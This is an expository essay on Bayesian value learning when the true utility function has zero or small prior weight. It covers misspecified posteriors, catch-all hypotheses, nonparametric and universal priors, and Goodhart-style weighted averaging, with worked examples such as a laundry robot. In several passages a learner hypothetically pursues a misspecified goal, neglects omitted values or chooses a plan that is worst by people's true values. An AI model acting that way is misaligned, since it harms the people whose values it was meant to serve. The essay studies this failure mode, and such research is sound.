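# Giving the true utility function nonzero prior probability: catch-all hypotheses, nonparametric priors and universal priors

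## When the true utility function is missing from a Bayesian prior

In Bayesian value learning, an artificial agent learns its goal from people instead of having its designers write it down. The agent starts with a set of candidate goals, observes what people do or say, shifts probability towards the candidates that best explain its observations, and acts on the result. Each candidate is a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how good it is. Two utility functions that differ only by a positive scaling and an added constant express the same preferences. Much of the literature instead uses reward functions, which score single states or actions, and treats the sum of rewards over time as utility. *Learning What to Value* (2011) defines agents of this kind as value learners and proposes them as an alternative to reinforcement learning, where the agent's goal is to maximize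 expected reward. The paper treats that goal as being at odds with human goals.

The hypothesis class is the set of candidate utility functions. Bayes' rule only moves probability among candidates that already have some. If the person's actual utility function is missing from the class, the learner can still become very confident in a wrong candidate.

### From choices to a posterior

The learner needs a prior, which gives each candidate $U$ a probability $P(U)$ before any evidence comes in. It also needs a likelihood: the probability that a person with utility function $U$ would produce the data $D$. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior:

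$$P(U \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid U)\,P(U)}{\sum_{V} P(D \mid V)\,P(V)}$$

The likelihood is where a model of people enters. If the model had people always choosing the best option, a single slip would rule out the true function for good. Most work therefore assumes noisily rational (or Boltzmann) choice, in which the probability of an option $c$ grows with the exponential of its value:

$$P(c \mid U) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

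The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the person always picks the best option. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use this form for many kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and switching a robot off, provided one can say which options the person was choosing from. They also derive the formula as the maximum-entropy distribution for someone whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. Another attraction is that the model satisfies Luce's choice axiom, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

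*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to the model, arguing that random noise does not cover all the ways people fall short of the optimum and that utility functions do not capture all of human motivation. This matters for a value learner because a wrong model of how people choose can spoil the inference even when the right utility function is among its hypotheses.

The learner scores each action $a$ by its posterior-weighted average utility, $\sum_U P(U \mid D)\,U(a)$, and takes the action with the highest score. The average depends on how the designers scaled each candidate utility function. *Loudness*, a note on priors over preferences, points out that halving all the numbers in one candidate doesn't change its preferences but generally changes what the learner does.

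### A robot with three candidates

Jeon and colleagues illustrate their formalism with a robot that finds its way around a rug. A variation on that setting, with made-up numbers, shows what happens when the truth is absent. Each evening a person carries laundry through the house by one of three routes: across the rug (the shortest), along the hallway, or through the kitchen (the longest). A robot watches and will later take over the job. It has three candidates with equal priors: the person cares about speed, about the rug, or about both. In fact the person cares about the rug and about quiet, because a child sleeps behind a door that the rug route and the hallway both pass. No candidate mentions noise. With $\beta = 1$, the values and the choice probabilities that follow from them are:

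| Utility function | Rug route | Hallway | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 (67%) | 1 (24%) | 0 (9%) |
| Rug | 0 (6%) | 2 (47%) | 2 (47%) |
| Speed and rug | 2 (21%) | 3 (58%) | 2 (21%) |
| Truth: rug and quiet (not on the list) | 0 (2%) | 2 (12%) | 4 (87%) |

On the first evening the person goes through the kitchen. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior of one third by its entry in the last column and rescaling gives posterior probabilities of 60.8% for "rug", 27.5% for "speed and rug" and 11.7% for "speed". Suppose the person takes the kitchen 17 times and the hallway 3 times over twenty evenings, which is close to what the true function predicts. The probability of "rug" is then more than 99.999%, about 380,000 times that of the runner-up.

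"Rug" gives the hallway and the kitchen the same value, so the tiny probability left on "speed and rug" breaks the tie in favour of the hallway. When the robot takes over, it therefore walks past the child's door every night, even though it watched the person avoid it on 17 evenings out of 20. The true function, which isn't on the list, would give those twenty evenings about 550 times the probability that "rug" gives them. The robot never computes that ratio because it only compares the listed candidates with one another. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) argues that uncertainty-tracking methods fail because they consider which hypothesis is correct but not whether any of them is.

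The posterior favors "rug" because it is the least bad predictor. The standard measure of how badly a candidate predicts is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount per observation by which the log probability under the truth exceeds the log probability under the candidate. Here it is 0.35 for "rug", 0.99 for "speed and rug" and 1.82 for "speed". With each observation, the log odds between two candidates shift on average by the difference between their divergences. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a survey of Bayesian statistics, gives the general result for a finite list and independent observations. The posterior probability of the candidate with the smallest divergence goes to 1, provided that the divergences are finite, one candidate is uniquely closest and every candidate starts with positive probability. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and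 van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version for infinite-dimensional models, though *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by examples that such results need further assumptions. The survey presents its theorem as a strong guarantee, which it is for prediction, but it offers little reassurance for a value learner because the candidate that best predicts laundry routes may be badly wrong about what matters.

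### Why a zero prior stays zero

In Bayes' rule, the prior $P(U)$ multiplies the likelihood, so if $P(U) = 0$, the posterior is zero whatever the data. That posterior becomes the prior for the next observation, so it stays zero after every update. In the robot's case, the true utility function has a posterior of zero even though the evidence favours it over "rug" by a factor of 550.

Unlike a zero prior, a very small prior can be overcome by evidence. Suppose the robot's list includes the true function with a prior probability of one in a million. The odds of the true function against "rug" grow by a factor of $e^{0.35}$, about 1.4, on an average evening, so the two become equally probable after about 37 evenings.

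The noise in the choice model also hides the problem. At any finite $\beta$, every choice has positive probability under every candidate, so no behaviour can rule out all the candidates. Jeon and colleagues note that in the noiseless limit, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must score at least as high as the others. These constraints can eliminate every candidate, which would at least reveal the problem.

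### Four meanings of "the truth is included"

The obvious fix is to include the true utility function in the prior. This could refer to at least four properties, and a prior can have some of them without the others.

The simplest way to include the true utility function in a prior is to give that exact function positive probability. This is possible with a finite list of candidates. It is also possible with an infinite sequence, for example by giving the first candidate probability 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on, so that the total is 1. A prior over a continuum of candidates can't give every candidate positive probability. Suppose the weight a person puts on quiet could be any real number between 0 and 1. At most nine values can have probability above 1/10 each, and in general fewer than $n$ can have probability above $1/n$ each, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. All the values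 with positive probability can therefore be listed in a single sequence, but no sequence contains every number in an interval. Nearly every value must then have probability zero, and under a prior with a density, such as the uniform prior, every value does.

By the argument above, the probability of the exact value stays at zero. The probability of the values around it can still grow. For example, the interval from 0.29 to 0.31 holds 2% under the uniform prior and may hold 99% after enough choices. So for a continuous prior, "nonzero prior mass on the truth" has to mean that the true function is in the prior's support, the set of functions whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. What counts as a neighbourhood depends on how one measures distance, so the choice of distance can affect which functions are in the support.

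Dominance concerns the probabilities of observations, not the utility functions themselves. A mixture dominates a hypothesis if it gives every possible sequence of observations at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. A positive prior $\pi(h)$ guarantees this, because the mixture is a sum that includes $\pi(h)$ times the probability under $h$. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the consequence in terms of trust in experts, where the learner's total log loss never exceeds that of expert $h$ by more than $\log(1/\pi(h))$. With a prior of one in a million, this bound is about 13.8 (in natural logarithms) over the whole future.

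Support does not imply dominance. Under a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the probability that the mixture gives to a typical run of $n$ tosses falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ relative to the probability under the true bias, so it does not stay above any fixed positive fraction of that probability. A mixture can also dominate the true distribution when the true utility function has prior zero. For example, a candidate with positive prior might agree with the person about every route on offer but disagree about whether to knock down the nursery wall. It would predict all the laundry evenings as well as the true function does.

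A posterior converges, or is consistent, if with enough data it puts nearly all its mass in any neighbourhood of the truth, however small. For a value learner, the truth here is mainly the pattern of choices, because the data can't distinguish between utility functions that predict the same choices. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* reports Freedman's proof that, when each observation can take only finitely many values, the posterior converges exactly when the truth is in the prior's support. In larger spaces, the posterior can fail to converge even when the truth is in the support, and not only in contrived cases. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) works through a model that Linero had encountered as a reviewer.

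The model uses a Dirichlet process, a prior over probability distributions built around a guess $H$, with a number $\alpha$ that sets how much weight the guess gets. Every draw from this prior is a discrete distribution, so no draw equals the continuous distribution $P_0$ that generates the data. $P_0$ is still in the prior's support, because draws can come arbitrarily close to it. Linero also puts a prior on $\alpha$. Samples from a discrete distribution tend to repeat values, but samples from $P_0$ never do, so under the model the lack of repeats is evidence for a large $\alpha$, which pulls the estimate towards $H$. If the prior on $\alpha$ has sufficiently light tails, the posterior still converges to $P_0$. If the tails are exponential, it converges to a fixed blend of $P_0$ and $H$. For an exponential prior with rate 1, solving Linero's equation gives $H$ about 32% of the weight in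 the blend. With a heavier-tailed half-Cauchy prior, the posterior converges to $H$, whatever $P_0$ is.

Schwartz showed in 1965 that the posterior converges to the truth if the truth is in the prior's Kullback-Leibler support, meaning that every neighbourhood of the truth measured by that divergence has positive prior probability. Linero's prior fails this stricter test. Doob's theorem of 1949 guarantees convergence for every truth outside a set of prior probability zero, but the value learner has to worry about a truth that itself has prior probability zero. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) warns that these exceptional sets can be very large in nonparametric settings.

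### Agents smaller than their world

Guarantees for Bayesian learners often start from realizability, the assumption that the truth is in the hypothesis class. Demski and Garrabrant give a reason to doubt it that has nothing to do with careless design. An agent that is part of its world is smaller than its world. To model that world in every detail it would have to model itself in every detail, and the self-model alone would be as big as the whole agent. So it cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis, let alone a distribution over many. Their foil is AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior covers all computable environments. AIXI escapes the difficulty only by standing outside the environments it models and by being uncomputable itself. A world that reacts to the agent's model makes things worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a construction team that sees a map of its unfinished road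 and builds so as to prove the map wrong, in which case no map is correct. (Learners that model each other face this in earnest: in game theory, where realizability goes by Kalai and Lehrer's term "grain of truth", the assumption itself can be inconsistent.)

The bound on log loss holds without realizability, but many other guarantees may not. The posterior can swing back and forth forever. For example, if a fair coin is tossed repeatedly and the only hypotheses are that heads has probability 1/4 or 3/4, the log odds follow a random walk that keeps crossing zero. Demski and Garrabrant also list poor calibration and bad estimates of latent variables, the hidden quantities that a model uses to explain the data. Bad estimates of latent variables should be the most worrying problem for value learning, because a utility function is a latent variable behind a person's choices.

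The scope of the argument is open to dispute. A small agent might have a short, exact description of the world's physics but be unable to work out what follows from it. Demski and Garrabrant grant this, but a Bayesian has to know what each hypothesis predicts before it can score it. A utility function might also be far simpler than the world it ranks. But *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, an essay on optimizing under uncertainty about goals, doubts that a "true" utility function exists, and that a hypothesis class would represent it explicitly if it did. One reply under the essay avoids the problem by defining the desired utility function as the output of some constructive process applied to human behaviour, which a massive enough class would contain. That seems right, but it relies on the process, which could itself be the wrong one.

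### The remedies and three questions for them

Several proposals try to give the true utility function a nonzero prior probability. The simplest adds a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", and reserves some probability for it. A related approach has the robot test whether any of its hypotheses fits the person's behaviour and learn less when none does. Nonparametric priors, such as Gaussian processes and Dirichlet processes, replace a short list of hypotheses with a space of functions that has no fixed number of parameters. Universal priors, such as Solomonoff's, cover everything a computer program can specify and give shorter programs more weight. For learners that model each other, reflective oracles extend the hypothesis class so that it can include the other learners' strategies.

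The first question about each approach is whether it includes the truth, and in which of the four senses. The second is whether anyone can compute it. Jeon and colleagues remark that even the ordinary posterior over rewards is often intractable, and that practitioners approximate it or settle for the single best-fitting function. The third is whether it gives an optimizer any guidance, since including the truth may not be enough for good decisions. In the laundry robot's case, a fourth entry reading "something else" could account for the 17 evenings in the kitchen, but the robot would still have no value to assign to the hallway.

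## What a positive prior weight on the true utility function secures

Suppose one of these remedies works, and the true utility function, paired with a correct model of how people choose, has positive prior probability $w$. The learner then has a strong guarantee on its predictions but a much weaker one on its decisions.

### A limit on bad predictions

Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the true hypothesis gives to a sequence of observations $x$, and let $\xi(x)$ be the probability that the learner's whole mixture gives to it. Because the truth has weight $w$, the mixture dominates it: $\xi(x) \ge w\,\mu(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

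$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(x)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{\mu(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w}.$$

A forecaster who gave probability $p$ to the actual outcome incurs a log loss of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The left-hand side is therefore the extra loss the learner incurs by not knowing the truth from the start. With $w = 2^{-20}$, the extra loss is at most 20 bits in total. If the true hypothesis predicts every observation with certainty, the learner incurs at least one bit of extra loss each time it gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 20 times.

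Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) extends the result to other losses. Suppose the loss on each prediction is between 0 and 1, and let $L_\mu$ and $L_\xi$ be the expected total losses of a predictor that knows the truth and of one that uses the mixture. Then $\sqrt{L_\xi}$ exceeds $\sqrt{L_\mu}$ by at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1/w)}$. For $w = 2^{-20}$ this bound is about 5.3, so if $L_\mu$ is 10,000, $L_\xi$ is at most about 11,080.

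The truth doesn't have to be in the class. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that a nearby hypothesis is enough, provided its total divergence from the truth never exceeds a constant $c$, which is then added to the bound. The laundry robot's "rug" hypothesis doesn't meet this condition because its total divergence grows by 0.35 every evening.

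These results all bound errors about observations, not errors about value. Hutter's theorem takes the loss function as given, but a value learner doesn't know the loss function. If a candidate differs from the true utility function only about the nursery wall, Bayes' rule multiplies both their weights by the same likelihood every evening, so the ratio between them stays at its prior value. The true function's weight is unlikely to fall far, since at any given time the probability that it is below a tenth of its prior value is at most one in ten. But it need not grow much either, and it may still be small when the learner has to act.

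### The weight sets a rate of exchange

Suppose the evidence has run out and ten candidates remain, the true function and nine rivals, each with weight 0.1 and each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The learner can choose between two actions:

| Action | Value by the true function | Value by each rival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The learner picks A, the worst possible result by the true function, although B would have done well by all ten.

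Abram Demski's essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* explains why. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The weight on a utility function sets the rate at which the learner trades its value against the value of the others, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the outcome. Moving from B to A lowers the true function's value by 0.7, or 0.07 after weighting. It raises the value of each of nine rivals by 0.1, which adds up to 0.09 after weighting, so the learner prefers A. In the discussion under the essay, Demski considers an AI that gives probability one half to "make paperclips" and one half to "make staples". It has no reason to split its metal evenly. It might look for an object that serves as both, but if such an object takes too much metal, the AI will do better in expectation by gambling all the metal on one of the two.

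A positive weight does make the learner's decisions Pareto optimal. If another action were at least as good according to every candidate and strictly better according to the true one, its weighted sum would be higher and the learner would have picked it. Hutter proves the corresponding property for predictors, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists Pareto optimality among the properties of Bayesian agents that give positive weight to every environment in their class. The property is weak, though, since action A has it just because B is worse according to all nine rivals.

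Whether A is a mistake depends on where the weights came from. If each of the ten functions is equally likely to be the true one, A yields 0.72 on average and is the better bet. Demski grants this both when the true function is drawn from the learner's distribution and when the distribution captures someone's exact uncertainty. Stuart Armstrong, whose defence of Bayesian averaging prompted the essay, stresses the point more in *When Goodharting is optimal*. In his example, a robot can collect reward on a left square or a right square and is unsure which of two reward functions is correct. It goes to the square favoured by the slightly more probable function and stays there forever. Judged in advance by either function, this beats moving back and forth, which wastes turns between the squares, even though staying seems to neglect the less probable function.

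The argument requires each function to be equally likely to end up as the more probable one. Armstrong expects this condition to fail for human values because they are complicated and most priors penalize complexity, which gives simple proxies a higher prior probability. He considers this the hardest of his conditions to meet, and guaranteeing that $w$ is above zero does not make it easier.

### The one-half threshold

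How much weight would be enough? *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* offers a first-pass answer of more than one half, which the following argument recovers. Let every candidate run from 0 to 1, and suppose that some available plan $b$ scores 1 by the true function. The expected value of $b$ is then at least $w$, even if every rival gives it 0. A plan that scores only $t$ by the true function has an expected value of at most $wt + (1-w)$, which it reaches if every rival gives it 1. The learner can prefer that plan only if $wt + (1 - w) \ge w$, so whatever it chooses must satisfy

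$$t \ge 2 - \frac{1}{w}.$$

At $w = 0.5$ or below, the bound is zero or negative and guarantees nothing. Just above 0.5, it guarantees very little. It guarantees a third of the best attainable value at 0.6, two thirds at 0.75, and about 89% at 0.9.

The derivation needs a common bounded range. Without one, no weight below 1 is enough, since a rival with weight 0.01 whose values run from 0 to 1,000 can outweigh a true function with weight 0.99. The derivation also needs the true function's top score to be attainable. The claim that a smaller weight guarantees nothing depends on a worst case, in which some plan gets the top score under every rival and the bottom score under the true function, while the true function's best plan gets the bottom score under every rival. Demski argues that nobody can call this case improbable without assuming something about what highly optimized plans look like.

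### Steep losses and values defined by construction

Armstrong replied in the comments that the threshold holds only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If utility drops steeply when some key variable is lost, he expects the damage to be limited. The derivation above doesn't involve resources, but diminishing returns make the worst case harder to reach, because a little attention to a neglected good then achieves a lot.

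An example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how the size of the weight affects the outcome. Happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ compete for resources under the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, neither can fall below zero, and true utility is $x + y$. The best outcome has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the learner gives the true function weight $w$ and puts the rest on happiness alone, it maximizes $x + wy$. With $w = 0.1$, it chooses about 4.18 of happiness and 0.86 of beauty, for a true total of 5.05. A weight far below one half is therefore enough here for the learner to choose some beauty. But if the world started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, this learner makes it worse. It would need a weight of one quarter to match the starting total.

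Armstrong's example in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* has 1,005 variables. The agent knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 to invest, with diminishing returns on each variable. If its goal is the average of the five known variables, it puts 200 into each and neglects everything else. If its goal is the expected average of all 105 that matter, it spreads its investment more widely but puts almost nothing into a few "stiff" variables that are harder to raise. If its goal is the expected minimum of the 105, which treats losing any one of them as a disaster, it raises the five known variables and all the ordinary unknown ones to the same level. Once there are 40 stiff variables, the chance that at least one matters is nearly 99%, and the agent protects those too.

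The agent behaves well here because its designer specified the full list of variables, how many of them matter, and that each is better high than low. Demski replied that some further assumption does seem necessary, but he wasn't sure he wanted it to be about resources. Armstrong explained that by "resources" he meant that the best utility function resembles a smoothed minimum of several features. That is a substantive claim about human values, and it helps the learner only if the candidate utility functions reflect it. Armstrong's later essay *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* concedes that the problem will always remain if key variables are missing. It adds that misclassifying a variable, for example by treating something indispensable as one more good to trade away, has the same effect. Errors about how many variables matter do less harm.

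Armstrong's other reply, mentioned earlier, defines the desired utility function as the output of a constructive process, so a large enough class must contain it. The process uses "normative assumptions", rules for turning observations into changes in the estimated values. Demski suspected that a process designed without relying on realizability would be more robust, partly because such a large class may not be available in practice. He added that he hadn't fully absorbed the point and might change his mind. Even if Armstrong is right, his definition guarantees only that the class contains the function, not how much prior probability the function gets. A class that large has to spread its probability over a great many functions, which could leave the right one far below any useful threshold.

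### Overlap between the candidates

Demski's own answer to the worst case is more promising. Candidates that still have substantial weight after learning must all have fitted the same behaviour or the same human intuitions, so they should agree on a lot. In the ten-candidate example, if one of the nine rivals also gives action A a value of 0, A's expected value falls to 0.64 and the learner chooses B.

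The one-half threshold applies to groups as well as to single functions. If candidates with a combined weight above one half all give one plan 0 and another plan 1, the learner will not choose the first plan. The true function doesn't have to belong to the group. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* similarly proposes that a person's actual preferences can be missing from the list as long as, for every plan the person would veto, some listed candidate would veto it too.

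The commenter wants a dissenting candidate to trigger a question to the human overseer. In the example, a learner that could learn the true function would choose B if A fails on that function and A otherwise, for an expected value of 0.79. The answer would raise its expected value by 0.07, so it will ask if asking lowers expected value by less than that. Demski accepts that uncertainty gives a learner a reason to investigate, but a limited one, and available evidence may be unable to distinguish the candidates that remain at the end. The learner then optimizes a mixture of those candidates.

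Overlap can also fail for the plan the learner chooses. Suppose every rival's value for every plan lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. The chosen plan then falls short of the best one by at most $2(1-w)\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound is 0.09 when $w = 0.1$ and 0.10 when $w = 0$, so it is small mainly because the candidates agree, and the positive prior lowers it only slightly. But the agreement comes from feedback, and it applies to plans like the ones people have given feedback on. Demski argues that there are many more unfamiliar plans, that the candidates vary more on them, and that a search for the highest average value will tend to end up there. Some candidates may give the chosen plan a very low value but have too little weight to change the choice.

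How much harm this does depends on how the candidates' goals interact. *When Goodharting is optimal* explains this using the Pareto boundary, the set of policies that cannot score higher on one reward function without scoring lower on another. If the boundary is well rounded, a compromise sacrifices little of each goal, and a small error in the weights has a small effect. If it is flat, a small error can move the outcome from one extreme to the other. Armstrong expects the worst problems when goals are directly opposed, such as making people happy and minimizing suffering no matter what else is lost, and lesser ones when goals only compete for resources.

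### A common scale

So far every candidate utility function has ranged from 0 to 1. Some such convention is needed because multiplying one candidate by 10 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but has the same effect on the learner's choice as multiplying its weight by 10. In the example with actions A and B, multiplying the true function by 1.3 is enough to make the learner choose B. A prior that puts 10% on the true function is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies how the candidates are scaled.

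With $\beta$ fixed, doubling a candidate utility function's values changes its predictions, because it implies that the person chooses more consistently. But how consistently someone chooses is different from how much is at stake for them, so the choice model doesn't measure the stakes.

Armstrong recommends normalizing all the candidates so that the learner doesn't devote its effort to whichever function reaches enormous values. He adds that every standard method introduces some distortion. For instance, scaling every function to the same range between its worst and best outcomes penalizes a function whose best outcome is a remote utopia, because all the realistic options get nearly the same score.

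Demski mentions a rule that avoids the scaling problem, though he expects it to have problems of its own. The learner raises each candidate's value to the power of its weight and maximizes the product. Rescaling a candidate then multiplies every plan's score by the same constant, which doesn't affect the choice. Action A scores zero, so the learner chooses B, and it would keep choosing B until A was worth about 0.21 by the true function. In the paperclip case, each product's share of the metal equals its candidate's weight, so each gets half. But the choice now depends heavily on where each candidate's zero point is, which didn't matter for the weighted sum. If any candidate with positive weight, however absurd, gives a plan zero, the plan's total score is zero. A learner that maximizes the minimum across candidates is more cautious still, and *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*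 argues against it. Armstrong thinks that if there is a good reason for such caution, the designer should write that reason into the candidate functions, where the learner can weigh it against other gains.

### If there is no true utility function

All of this assumes that there is a true utility function, whose prior weight is $w$. Demski thinks it is closer to reality to say that people don't exactly have a utility function. In that case the prior has no true function to include, and it has no obvious meaning to ask how much value the learner lost. He says he doesn't know how to pose the question of how well such a learner does, but leaves open that someone might find a useful analysis.

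Neth's paper builds on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which the world has several features, each of which takes resources to increase, and an optimizer maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. In the long run, the optimizer drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on omitted features could have gone to the features in the proxy. To conclude that this is harmful, Neth needs only a condition called Actual Balance, which says that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. This condition requires a ranking of states from better to worse, but the ranking can leave some pairs of states unranked and needs no numerical values. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, implies only that the optimizer misses the best state, and instead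 of a ranking it requires only that a best state exists.

A mixture of candidate utility functions is itself a proxy, and it leaves out the features that none of its candidates include. Even without a true utility function, one can therefore ask whether the candidates all omit some feature whose loss would leave people worse off than they are now. Neth warns that a whole set of proxies can omit such a feature if nobody is able to measure it. Including every feature is not enough to prevent harm either. In the happiness and beauty example, the learner with $w = 0.1$ had both features in its mixture and still made the world worse.

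## A "none of the above" hypothesis and how its probability is updated

Philosophers of science use the catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", because the true theory may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Adding it to a list of candidates makes the list cover every possibility by definition, but calculating with the catch-all is harder.

### Savage and Barnard on "something else"

The blog post *G.A. Barnard* reproduces part of a debate among statisticians published in 1962. George Barnard argued that the probabilities of hypotheses add to one only if the list is exhaustive, and that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of a given observation under "something else" would be vague, but expected the hypothesis itself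 to be very improbable in most cases.

Savage's example was the melting point of californium. Anyone who asks for it assumes that there is one, although the metal might turn straight into gas or soften gradually like glass. Bayes' theorem still gives a posterior for the melting point, conditional on there being one, but the calculation doesn't involve the other possibilities.

Barnard asked what the probability is that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody knows, and a hypothesis can't take part in Bayesian updating unless it gives the data a probability. Dennis Lindley thought this irrelevant, because a posterior describes only the hypotheses that someone has suggested, and the prior for all the others could be some small number ε. Barnard pointed out that ε might be anything up to one. He also doubted that a probability of one third calculated from one list of alternatives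 is comparable with one third calculated from another. Lindley said he would bet at 2 to 1 in either case. Barnard answered that this made sense only if Lindley knew the truth was on the list, and I. J. Good suggested making a conditional bet.

The suggestion works for statisticians, because a conditional bet is void if its condition fails, but not for a value learner, whose actions have consequences whether or not its list of candidates contains the truth. The laundry robot can't take back a week of walking past the nursery door if it later turns out that none of its candidates was right.

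### How much probability to hold back

The philosopher Abner Shimony was less confident than Savage that the catch-all is improbable. His "tempered personalism" lets people choose their own priors within certain limits. In *Vindication*, a reply to his critic Paul Teller, Shimony gives the main limit, which is that a seriously proposed hypothesis must get a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance by the end of the investigation. According to Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, Shimony also recommended fairly low priors for the theories on the list and a fairly high one for the catch-all, because science is difficult and often nobody has yet thought of the theory that eventually succeeds. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, add that Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior.

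Much depends on which hypotheses count as seriously proposed. Shimony thought a precise definition would be arbitrary and a loose one would leave too much to personal judgment. He settled for a rough criterion, on which a proposal is serious if it is made in circumstances that have led to good guesses in the past. Teller objected that only experience can show whether such proposals are closer to the truth than others. Shimony agreed that the record of science must be considered, but argued that any conclusion from it involves an enormous extrapolation. The extrapolation would be larger still for utility functions, because physics has a long list of successful proposals, whereas nobody has ever confirmed a complete utility function for a person.

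### The undefined likelihood

Suppose a learner has explicit hypotheses $H_1, \dots, H_n$ and a catch-all $C$. After evidence $E$, the posterior of any listed hypothesis is

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j) + P(C)\,P(E \mid C)}.$$

The designer can pick a value for $P(C)$, but Barnard asked for $P(E \mid C)$. Salmon explains that this likelihood is hard to supply because the catch-all is equivalent to a disjunction of all the hypotheses that nobody is considering. Some of them entail the evidence and others make it nearly impossible, so the likelihood of the catch-all is an average over unknown hypotheses with unknown weights. Estimating it would require guessing the future history of science. Because $P(E \mid C)$ appears in the denominator of every posterior, none of the listed hypotheses has a definite posterior either.

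In the laundry robot example, the posterior depends heavily on the catch-all's likelihood. Suppose the three candidates have priors of 0.3 each and the catch-all has 0.1. "Rug", the candidate that fitted best, gives the twenty observed evenings a probability of about 2.6 in ten million. If the catch-all's likelihood is zero, the posterior of "rug" is above 99.999%, as before. If it is one, the posterior of "rug" is below one in a million. A likelihood of one is extreme but possible, because the catch-all includes the hypothesis that the person had planned exactly this sequence of routes. The designer could restrict the catch-all to hypotheses with the same choice probabilities every evening. Its likelihood would then be at most 0.00021, the value for a hypothesis that gives the kitchen 85% and the hallway 15%. But the posterior of "rug" could still be anywhere between about 0.4% and 99.999%.

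Savage's advice to keep the prior small therefore doesn't keep the posterior small. A comment under *G.A. Barnard* makes a different complaint about small priors, which is that the catch-all might need a long time to grow large enough to send anyone looking for new theories. Without a likelihood, one can't even calculate whether it is growing. (A universal distribution behind the finite list would supply the missing number, an option that comes up again with universal priors.)

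### Comparing only the listed hypotheses

Salmon avoids the problem by giving up on absolute posteriors. If one divides the posterior of one listed theory by that of another, their common denominator cancels, and the catch-all disappears with it:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \cdot \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}.$$

Scientists can use this ratio to decide which of two theories to prefer. Salmon agrees with the historian Thomas Kuhn that scientists in mature sciences always choose among the available theories and never judge one theory in isolation. If they are right, scientists need only this ratio to evaluate theories.

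A ratio between two theories doesn't show whether both are in trouble, as Salmon's own example from optics illustrates. In 1831 David Brewster complained that the wave theory of light could not explain the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. It gave no reason why a gas would block light of one precise wavelength and let through light of almost the same wavelength. The particle theory, which Brewster preferred, had no explanation either. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong at this point, and the lines did turn out to be among the phenomena that helped to overthrow classical physics. The laundry robot already has ratios between its hypotheses, and they lead it down the wrong corridor.

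### Carving a new hypothesis out of the catch-all

The catch-all is more useful when someone proposes a new hypothesis. An ordinary Bayesian has no rule for this, because a hypothesis that wasn't on the list has a prior of zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn supply a rule in a framework they call open-minded Bayesianism. They treat a statistical hypothesis as a probability function over the possible evidence, or a set of such functions. The catch-all is the set of all probability functions that the listed hypotheses don't cover. They assign no weights within this set, so the catch-all has a range of likelihoods.

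In Wenmackers and Romeijn's example, a food inspector thinks that each dish from a restaurant has a 1% chance of Salmonella if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for the careful kitchen and 0.00032 for the careless one, so with equal priors, carelessness is now over three million times as probable. But both numbers are tiny, and it occurs to her that her test strips might be contaminated, in which case five positives were certain. With equal priors again, this new hypothesis is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Wenmackers and Romeijn want to allow her to count the five old results in its favor.

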